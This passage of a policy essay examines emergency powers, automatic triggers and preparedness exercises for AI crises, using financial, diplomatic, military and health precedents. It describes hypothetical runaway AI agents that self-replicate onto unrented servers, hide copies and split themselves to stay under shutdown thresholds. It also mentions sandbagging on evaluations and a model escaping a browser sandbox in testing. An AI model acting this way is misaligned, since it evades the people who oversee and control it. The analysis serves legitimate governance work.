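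Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs in 2025, and opponents sued. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The president can still freeze assets under the law, but the ruling suggests that presidents will have trouble finding new powers in the general wording of old laws. Courts might raise the same objection to a claim that IEEPA lets the government shut down data centres.

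Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but suspended their own rulings during the appeal, so the tariffs stayed in force until the final decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026). By then, importers had been paying some of them for more than a year. Trump then announced replacements under other laws, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates the President's IEEPA Tariffs in Learning Resources, Inc* (2026). Judicial review did not slow the president down at the start, but it also did little to protect people while the tariffs lasted.

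In 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to a model that Anthropic was offering to the public. Anthropic could not check the nationality of its users on that scale, so the controls in effect shut the model down worldwide, according to Lawfare's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*. The government said that a partner had bypassed the model's safeguards in a way that enabled a cyberweapon. Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow, already known to regulators and present in competing models. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

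This power does not depend on a declared emergency, so it has none of the time limits that come with one. Informal pressure has even fewer limits. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes how the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI will have had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it agreed. Such a request can take effect as soon as a company agrees, but nobody votes on it and courts have no order to review.

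In the EU, emergency powers belong mainly to the member states, which are responsible for their own national security. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the AI Act to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a company that refuses. But the Act regulates products on the European market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a recall might not have covered them.

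For wider measures, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the member states' governments adopt measures proposed by the Commission by qualified majority, without the European Parliament's consent. During the 2022 energy crisis, they adopted a cap on some electricity companies' revenues 22 days after the Commission proposed it. That was much faster than the three years the AI Act took, but far too slow for the runaway agents.

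| Power | What it could do about runaway agents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US) | Make companies provide information | No clear power to order a shutdown |
| Export controls (US) | Stop a company offering a model | Copies outside the company's control keep running |
| IEEPA (US) | Freeze payments and block foreign transactions | Needs a largely foreign threat |
| Communications Act, section 706 (US) | Close or take over communications networks | Written before the internet; wired networks only in a war or under threat of one |
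| AI Act (EU) | Restrict or recall a model | Covers models on the European market |
| Article 122 (EU) | New measures without Parliament's consent | Took weeks in 2022 |

All of these powers depend on people and companies obeying them. An order can make a cloud provider cut off a customer, but it has no effect on an AI agent or on a server whose owner ignores American and European law.

### Which part of the delay gets shorter?

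Emergency powers mainly shorten decision time. In the runaway-agents example, the company and two governments needed 30 hours to agree on a shutdown, and the whole response took 78. If one official in each country could order the shutdown alone, and the two officials needed 6 hours to coordinate, the response would take 54 hours and meet the 72-hour deadline. The two governments would still have to agree, because an emergency declared in one country does not bind the other. Execution might also be a little faster, because technicians would not have to persuade data-centre owners to let them in.

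Emergency powers would have saved very little time in the July attack, because nearly all of the delay was detection time. An instant decision would have saved at most five and a half hours. Powers to demand information could shorten detection, but only if governments use them routinely, before they have any reason to declare an emergency.

Leaders must also believe a warning before they declare an emergency. President Trump could declare a national emergency over COVID-19 without a vote, but he did not do so until March 2020, 43 days after the WHO's international alarm. With AI, leaders would have even less to go on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *AI Emergency Preparedness*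 (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a clearer division of responsibility between agencies and a US government unit whose duties would include alerting national security advisers. If responsibility is unclear, even a president with sweeping powers can lose days while officials work out who should alert him.

If one person can declare an emergency alone, one person's false alarm can start one. Ackerman's design moves most deliberation to after the first action, so it best suits measures that people can reverse. Disconnecting a group of servers for a week would cost their owners money and could endanger patients if hospitals relied on them, but technicians could reconnect most of them. Mass arrests and purges are much harder to undo, and they would do little against software.

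A power for AI emergencies could therefore be much narrower than martial law. It could let an official disconnect specified computers for seven days, with exceptions for hospitals and other essential services. It would give no authority over the press, elections or the courts. Seven days would cover the 72-hour window, and the legislature could then question the engineers and examine the logs before deciding whether to keep the computers disconnected.

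## Can decisions be made in advance through automatic triggers?

Even a narrow power to disconnect computers for seven days requires an official to decide during a crisis whether to use it. With a trigger, institutions make that decision in advance. They agree on a response and on the condition that will automatically start it, just as heat from a fire opens a sprinkler.

A trigger has five parts. For the runaway AI agents, the company and the two governments might have agreed on these:

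| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measured condition | Copies of an agent running on servers the company did not rent |
| Threshold | 64 copies |
| Certification | Two engineers from different organisations confirm the count |
| Response | Data centres in three countries disconnect those servers for seven days |
| Override | An official in either government can cancel within an hour |

People deliberate in advance, when they write these rules, so the 30 hours of decision time could shrink to the one hour allowed for cancelling. The whole response would then take 49 hours instead of 78. An engineer would still need 20 hours to notice the copies, and managers might still spend 16 hours arguing that they were a billing fault.

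Agreeing before a crisis can also be easier than agreeing during one. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people agree more readily on a general rule than on a single decision, because they do not yet know who will gain from the rule. But they also know less about the crisis than they will when it comes.

### Halting the stock market

The fastest triggers are in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, a pause no committee could have ordered in time. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

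The market-wide circuit breakers, which exchanges had introduced after the crash of October 1987, did not halt trading that day. They required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell slightly less than that. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. Regulators later approved a lower first threshold, a 7% fall in the broader S&P 500, and let it apply until 3:25 p.m. A fall of 7% or 13% now halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day.

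The S&P 500 fell 7%, the threshold for an automatic trading halt, on four days in March 2020. This took about four minutes from the opening bell on 9 March and about one second on 16 March. Exchanges halted trading without anyone having to decide whether the pandemic justified it. The halts did not stop prices falling, and the index ended 16 March 12% down. But they gave traders 15 minutes to check their positions, so people could do some of their deliberating after the response had begun.

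China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016 it introduced circuit breakers that halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Both were triggered on the first day. Three days later they closed the market within half an hour of its opening, and the regulator suspended them that evening. Because the two thresholds were so close together, investors had reason to sell before the second one closed the market, and their selling pushed prices towards it. A trigger that people can anticipate may therefore help cause the event it was meant to contain.

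### Turning a veto round

The UN Security Council has used a trigger to get around its own slowness. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions resolution.

The Council's solution, known as snapback, reversed the default:

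1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council that Iran is seriously failing to keep it.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it does not pass one, the old sanctions return.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, so a veto could only help bring sanctions back. Russia and China voted for this arrangement in 2015, when nobody knew whether it would be used against their wishes.

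Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four. The sanctions returned on schedule at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

The 30 days began more than six years after Iran started openly exceeding the deal's limits on uranium enrichment, in July 2019. The three governments could have acted sooner but kept hoping for a negotiated settlement, and they acted in 2025 partly because the mechanism was due to expire in October. A trigger that governments must choose to use can save weeks of bargaining in the Council, but they may still hesitate for years before using it.

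Certification was also disputed. The United States tried to start snapback in August 2020, although it had left the deal two years earlier. It argued that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed or declined to support it, and the Council took no action. In 2025 Russia and China also rejected the European notification and said they would not recognise the restored sanctions. The European Union reimposed its own sanctions within two days. Snapback restored the UN sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent, but it could not make either country enforce them.

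### Paying before the flood

Aid agencies usually raise money after a disaster, when people have already sold their animals or gone hungry. In Bangladesh in 2020, the UN's emergency fund tried paying based on a forecast. It used two thresholds for floods on the Jamuna river. The first, about ten days before a predicted flood, was the signal for agencies to prepare. The second, about five days before, triggered the release of aid.

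The forecast crossed the first threshold on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of 23,434 households, mostly before the flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones that had missed the payment. The recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

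The threshold could be fairly loose because a false alarm would have done little harm. If the river had not flooded, poor families would still have received $53 they could use.

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds to investors, who earned high interest but would lose money if an outbreak met certain conditions. It arranged another $105 million in similar contracts. For a coronavirus, the outbreak had to be at least 12 weeks old and still growing, with at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank and at least 20 in a second country. An outside firm checked the figures.

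In early April 2020 the firm found that the growth condition had not been met. On 17 April it found that the condition had been met, and the bonds paid out about $196 million. This was 78 days after the WHO declared an international emergency and 108 days after it first picked up reports from Wuhan. The bonds had earlier paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people, because the outbreak never killed 20 people in any other country.

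The strict conditions kept down the interest that investors demanded, because looser ones would have made them more likely to lose money. But an outbreak is easiest to stop while it is new, small and confined to one country, and the conditions ruled out payment in each of those cases. Later that year, the Bank abandoned its plans for a second round of bonds.

### Too strict or too loose

Raising the threshold for an automatic trigger reduces false alarms but risks firing too late. Suppose software counts copies of the runaway agents, which double every six hours, starting from one at the first trace. Once the count reaches the threshold, officials have an hour to cancel the shutdown, and technicians need 12 hours to disconnect the servers. The table's last column shows how often we assume ordinary software faults would look the same.

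| Threshold | Hour reached | Shutdown complete | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 copies | 18 | hour 31 | 30 a year |
| 64 copies | 36 | hour 49 | 4 a year |
| 512 copies | 54 | hour 67 | 1 every 2 years |
| 4,096 copies | 72 | hour 85 | 1 every 20 years |

Only the last threshold misses the 72-hour deadline. A company that wanted few interruptions would choose 512 copies, which would leave five hours to spare if the count were accurate. If the agents hide half of their copies, the visible count reaches 512 six hours later, and the shutdown finishes at hour 73. With a threshold of 64, hiding half of the copies would still leave 17 hours. A threshold that is only just early enough can therefore fail when the agents can distort the count.

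Agents that know the threshold can avoid ever triggering it. If each of ten companies acts only at 512 copies, the agents can run 511 at each, or 5,110 in total, without setting off an alarm. People evade bank reporting rules in the same way. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers deposit $9,500 at a time. Congress eventually made it a crime to split deposits for this purpose.

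In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling used the example of a child told not to go into the water to explain how one state can wear down another's commitments. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little further, and no single step seems worth a quarrel.

A company could keep its threshold secret, but then outsiders couldn't check whether it had acted when it should have. Pooling the counts from all ten companies would work better, if they were willing to share them. A person can also act on a pattern the rule doesn't cover, which is a reason to let people start the response early as well as cancel it.

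### Plans that were hard to stop

The risk that a trigger will fire wrongly matters most when nobody can undo the response. In 1914 Germany's only plan for a major war was to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia, which needed weeks to assemble its forces. Once Russia began to mobilise, each day that Germany waited left it less time to defeat France. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany mobilised and declared war on Russia on 1 August, and on 4 August its troops entered Belgium on their way to France, although the quarrel had begun in the Balkans.

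On the evening of 1 August 1914, a misleading report from London convinced Kaiser Wilhelm II that Britain would keep France out of the war. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke said this was impossible because nobody could improvise railway timetables for more than a million men. The staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment in 1913. The general who had run the army's railway section later insisted that he could have managed it. Either way, the Kaiser had the authority to override the existing plan but no up-to-date plan to replace it.

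Historians disagree about how automatic the outbreak of war in 1914 was. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that the mobilisation plans themselves turned the crisis into a war. Marc Trachtenberg disputed this in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), arguing that political leaders understood what mobilisation meant and chose it. The tsar's behaviour supports this view, since he cancelled general mobilisation late on 29 July and ordered it again the next day. But the plans left leaders very little time, and each country's response met the condition for the next country's.

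Nuclear weapons reduced leaders' decision time from days to minutes. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads can destroy them. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and leaders would have only part of that time to decide.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction because he thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

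Petrov's job was to certify the warning, and Soviet leaders would still have had to order any launch. He did the job well because he knew something about American strategy that nobody had built into the software. Another officer might have passed the warning on. A stock exchange can safely halt trading without a person checking the trigger first, because it can reopen 15 minutes later if the halt was a mistake.

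### If-then commitments

AI developers have adopted a version of the trigger based on what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. A company without those safeguards ready would delay the model. In a later paper, Karnofsky (2024) sketched which capabilities might serve as tripwires.

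Such a commitment can take effect before anyone is hurt, whereas the pandemic bonds could not pay out until 250 people had died. It also lets people who disagree about the future agree on a rule. Someone who doubts that AI will soon help novices build biological weapons gives up little by promising safeguards if it does.

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, with a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In that case, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". One of the thresholds became relevant in May 2025, when Anthropic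 could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards, and did not have to pause because it had already prepared them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pause commitment when it took effect in February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, blamed stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation. The new policy puts more weight on published risk reports, and an appendix covers how competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic will do. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

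The employee who led the rewrite defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee had pushed for the change for about a year, thought that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work, and disliked committing the company to pause while others did not. The employee also conceded that Anthropic had let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now saw companies' safety commitments as worthless.

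The defence is right that a pause at one company does not stop a dangerous model at another. But competition was foreseeable in 2023. A commitment is most useful when keeping it has become difficult, and Anthropic dropped this one before it had ever forced a pause. Under earlier versions, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps to choose the board. Anthropic has since strengthened the Trust's role, and from April 2026 the Trust could request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. This improves certification but does not restore the commitment to pause.

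*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the criticism further. It describes conditions that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI system appearing to deceive its developers or faking good behaviour. It argues that models have since met such conditions and that companies should therefore pause now. The argument's weakness is that nobody made those commitments, so we can choose them to fit what happened. People have also learned since 2020 that a model can deceive its testers in an experiment without being able to do much damage. Still, if a company always finds a good reason to move the threshold when a model reaches it, the threshold does not constrain the company.

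### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's trigger fired in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

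On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its tighter security rules, although the finding was still preliminary. As in Bangladesh, people began preparing on a weaker signal while they waited for a stronger one.

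OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provided the confirmation 25 days later. In tests by experts, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken control of the computer underneath. It had also found two unknown flaws during a test that was supposed to use known ones. On the day of the confirmation, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it began offering the model to selected customers two days later.

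The trigger's condition was therefore much more definite than the response it required. OpenAI could test whether Astra broke into a browser, but it had to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. The framework doesn't specify what percentage would be enough, and OpenAI also relied on other layers of protection, including limits on who could use the most advanced abilities.

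OpenAI also certified its own compliance. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides. Management may also adjust the requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise. In August OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The thresholds may well need revising, since much of the framework dates from 2023, but the people revising them knew which of their models would be affected.

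Another difficulty is that a model could deliberately do badly in a test to stay below the threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging among the risks for which the company did not yet have good tests.

A smaller automatic trigger applies to Astra's users. Software monitors what the model is doing and stops anything that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but for companies that connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

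### Who can waive a trigger?

Whether a trigger holds under pressure depends largely on who can cancel it. The table includes two proposals that no government has adopted.

| Trigger | Who certifies the condition | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| US circuit breakers | Exchanges, from a public index | Exchanges can change the rule only with the regulator's approval |
| Snapback on Iran | Any state still in the deal | Nine Council members, if no permanent member objects |
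| Pandemic bonds | An outside firm | Neither the Bank nor the investors alone |
| German mobilisation, 1914 | The Kaiser and his advisers | The Kaiser, who had no alternative plan |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Anthropic | Anthropic's board, which dropped it |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | OpenAI's management | OpenAI's management |
| Waiting period for new models (proposed) | A government agency | The agency could extend it |
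| Conditional AI safety treaty (proposed) | National AI safety institutes | The institutes, or any state by leaving |

Unlike the other triggers, the two company triggers give control of the certification and the waiver to the party the response would hurt. This is like letting a bank whose share price is falling decide whether the stock exchange halts trading in its shares.

A waiver is still useful when a trigger fires by mistake, but an outsider who knows little about AI could also misuse it. Requiring a second party's agreement would reduce the temptation to use the waiver while keeping it available. The exchanges reduce that temptation by changing their rules publicly and in advance, never on the day of a crash.

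### Proposals since October 2026

OpenAI has begun to make stopping the default in its own training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that staff should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. By 18 November the company had adopted a process of this kind, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety reviews that a model must pass to reach each new stage. The run then stops unless someone makes the case for it, much as sanctions returned when nobody could pass a resolution. OpenAI had also built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This greatly shortens the time needed to carry out a decision on its own computers, but someone or something still has to send the command.

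On 30 November both OpenAI and Anthropic called for triggers that would bind the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes a series of capability thresholds, each of which companies could cross only after showing adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether they can reliably monitor what a model is doing. The idea builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

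OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave four successive pieces the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

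Perplexity takes little compute to measure and usually falls smoothly as models improve, so it could show early that a threshold is near. But models divide text into pieces in different ways, and a model that uses smaller pieces can score better without predicting the text any better. OpenAI's Pachocki accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

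Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a larger role for governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under his proposal, a regulator could block the training or release of a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Amodei suggested no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

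He also proposed a trigger that would not require anyone to measure or prove a model's danger. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Researchers could study the model during the wait, which the agency could extend. The agency would still have to judge what counts as much more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version that lets the model work on safety and security during the wait.

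Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its leaders chose to do this without a trigger, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company can end the delay as freely as it began it. Mowshowitz raises a deeper objection in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he says he thinks Amodei has to assume that careful management can make the risks acceptably small. If no adequate safeguards exist for a very capable model, a rule that allows the model once safeguards are in place will either block it indefinitely or lead people to accept safeguards that don't work.

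Treaty proposals try to deal with the competition that undid Anthropic's pledge. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a conditional treaty in which training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power would trigger strict audits. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. Computing power is easier to verify than capability, but it is a poorer guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

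Such a treaty would also need a voting rule for the institutes. If all of them had to agree to start a pause, any one country could protect its own companies by refusing. If a pause began at one institute's request and continued until the others voted to end it, as with snapback, a country could use false alarms to hold back its rivals. One compromise would let any institute start a pause of a few days but require a majority to extend it.

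## Do plans and exercises shorten the response?

A trigger fixes the response in advance, whereas plans and exercises are meant to prepare people to choose one. A playbook is a written plan that assigns roles and steps for a type of crisis. In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers talk through a simulated crisis. People who recommend these methods often claim that plans save time, that practice saves time, and that both improve decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a team that follows a plan may make fewer mistakes without being any faster.

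### Checklists in medical emergencies

The best experiments come from medicine, where researchers can stage the same crisis many times. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), 17 operating-room teams dealt with 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly assigned half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them, and every team did better with them.

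This is strong evidence that a plan can improve what people do under pressure. It provides little evidence about speed, because the researchers mainly measured missed steps. The checklists presumably also listed the steps the researchers were looking for. But other simulations had similar results. According to *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, teams on a simulated surgical ward omitted 10% of critical steps with a written aid and 33% without one.

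Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021), in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, timed treatments in 100 simulations at 22 Swedish primary care centres, where they randomly gave some teams checklists. Teams with checklists gave only one of ten emergency treatments sooner. They treated a patient in a coma from low blood sugar after a median of 632 seconds, compared with 756 for the other teams. This difference may be due to chance, because even if checklists had no effect, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent effect.

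Much of the delay came from unfamiliar equipment. Teams used an adrenaline injector 37 times and made mistakes 28 times, often by leaving the cap on or holding it upside down. In nine simulations they had trouble finding the glucose, a problem that a checklist reminding them to give it would not solve.

Practice may have helped more. After the first simulation, the teams got feedback and could try out their own equipment. In the second, the median time they took to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds to 96. But the second simulation was a different emergency and some team members had been replaced, so we can't credit the whole improvement to practice.

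Nine in ten people who had the checklists said they would use them in a real case, although the checklists had barely made them faster. Participants' opinions of a plan are therefore a poor guide to how much time it saves.

### What studies of exercises measure

Most research on emergency exercises relies on such opinions. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies. Participants gained knowledge and confidence, and their organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at whether people later responded better to a real emergency.

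*Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of the largest and most realistic exercises and found the same gap. None of the studies was a randomised trial.

| What the researchers assessed | Studies (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| How participants felt about the exercise | 7 |
| What people or organisations learned | 15 |
| How people acted in a real incident | 1 |
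| What happened to patients in a real incident | 1 |

Some of the 15 studies of learning recorded how long tasks took, but only during the exercises. The one study of a real incident covered a school shooting in Colorado that happened six months after an exercise. A single incident can't show how responders would have done without the exercise.

More recent work has much the same weakness. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies. Ten of them evaluated a single exercise, mostly by surveying participants or asking the organisers for their reflections. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that over 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia felt better prepared after a pandemic exercise, but that feeling had not been checked against a real pandemic.

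The bombing of the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017 gave researchers a rare chance to compare an exercise with a real attack. Two months earlier, health workers in the city had held two mass-casualty exercises, one of which simulated a suicide bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. They had practised a new plan for distributing patients among hospitals. The bombing killed 22 people, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

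Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared, and some said that following the recently practised plan had improved coordination. The main measures were the responders' own perceptions, so the paper's description of these findings as "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response is too generous. Still, a plan people had used two months earlier plausibly helped them.

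The public inquiry into the bombing found serious failures elsewhere in the response. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. Calls overwhelmed the police duty officer, a problem that an exercise had exposed a year before. Finding a weakness in an exercise doesn't shorten a later response unless someone fixes it.

Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* that simple simulations can teach many of the same things as full-scale ones. Organisations could therefore practise more often for the same money.

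### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scores countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both countries soon had many deaths from COVID-19.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found no correlation between a country's score and how long it took to confirm its first case. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*. Eight of the 13 studies on case numbers and testing also found no link with countries' scores, and seven of the 12 studies on deaths found higher death rates in countries with better scores.

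Later analyses were more favorable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the UK and the major EU countries, higher scores correlated with more deaths per person early in the pandemic (0.52) but with fewer by July 2021 (−0.55).

Differences in counting explain part of the early puzzle. Countries that detect disease well also record more of their deaths, which makes them look worse than countries that miss them. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for missing deaths and for the age of the population. After the correction, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths 300 days into a country's epidemic, although the uncertainty range ran from no reduction to nearly 20%.

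Wealth is harder to separate from preparedness. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied excess deaths, the number above what earlier years would predict, in 59 countries. Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly disappeared within the group of advanced economies and within the group of emerging ones. Advanced economies scored 58 on average and emerging ones 47. If, for example, advanced economies had 5% excess deaths and emerging ones 15%, preparedness would seem to save lives across the whole sample even if it made no difference within either group.

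Jang and colleagues could clearly link only two parts of the index to fewer excess deaths in 2021, early detection and the "risk environment", which covers conditions such as political stability. The index therefore seems to measure a country's general capacity better than it measures how quickly leaders will use that capacity.

### Plans for a different crisis

In July 2024, Baroness Hallett's first report for the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. The country's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, focused on coping with the effects of a virus that was assumed to spread anyway, and had little on stopping one. The government largely abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived, but by then it had probably delayed the response by giving leaders false confidence.

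In 2016, British officials held a small exercise on MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. They held a much larger exercise on influenza that year, but had still not finished carrying out many of its recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

South Korea, through luck or better guessing, rehearsed a scenario closer to what happened. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen disease specialists there practised responding to a family that catches an unknown pneumonia on a trip to China. They worked out how to identify and test for an unfamiliar pathogen. The country confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020 and approved a commercial test on 4 February.

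After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government strengthened its laboratories and contact tracing and made it possible to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Those reforms probably mattered more than the exercise, which was one day of discussion. But the specialists did rehearse how to identify an unknown disease, which would have been useful in many outbreaks.

Even a plan for the right crisis may go unused. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators prepared plans for winding up or rescuing large banks without taxpayers' money. The plan for Credit Suisse was to wipe out its shareholders and turn some of its bonds into new shares, so that the bank could reopen after a weekend with enough capital. The Swiss authorities had this plan ready when customers rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, but on 19 March they instead arranged a takeover by the rival bank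 UBS, using emergency powers and public guarantees.

Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that using the plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis. Two American banks had collapsed the week before, and nobody had tried such a plan on a bank of this size. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from many countries, later judged that the plan would have been feasible. The plan gave the authorities a fallback if the talks with UBS failed, but they still had to negotiate the solution they used within a few days.

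### Rehearsing an AI crisis

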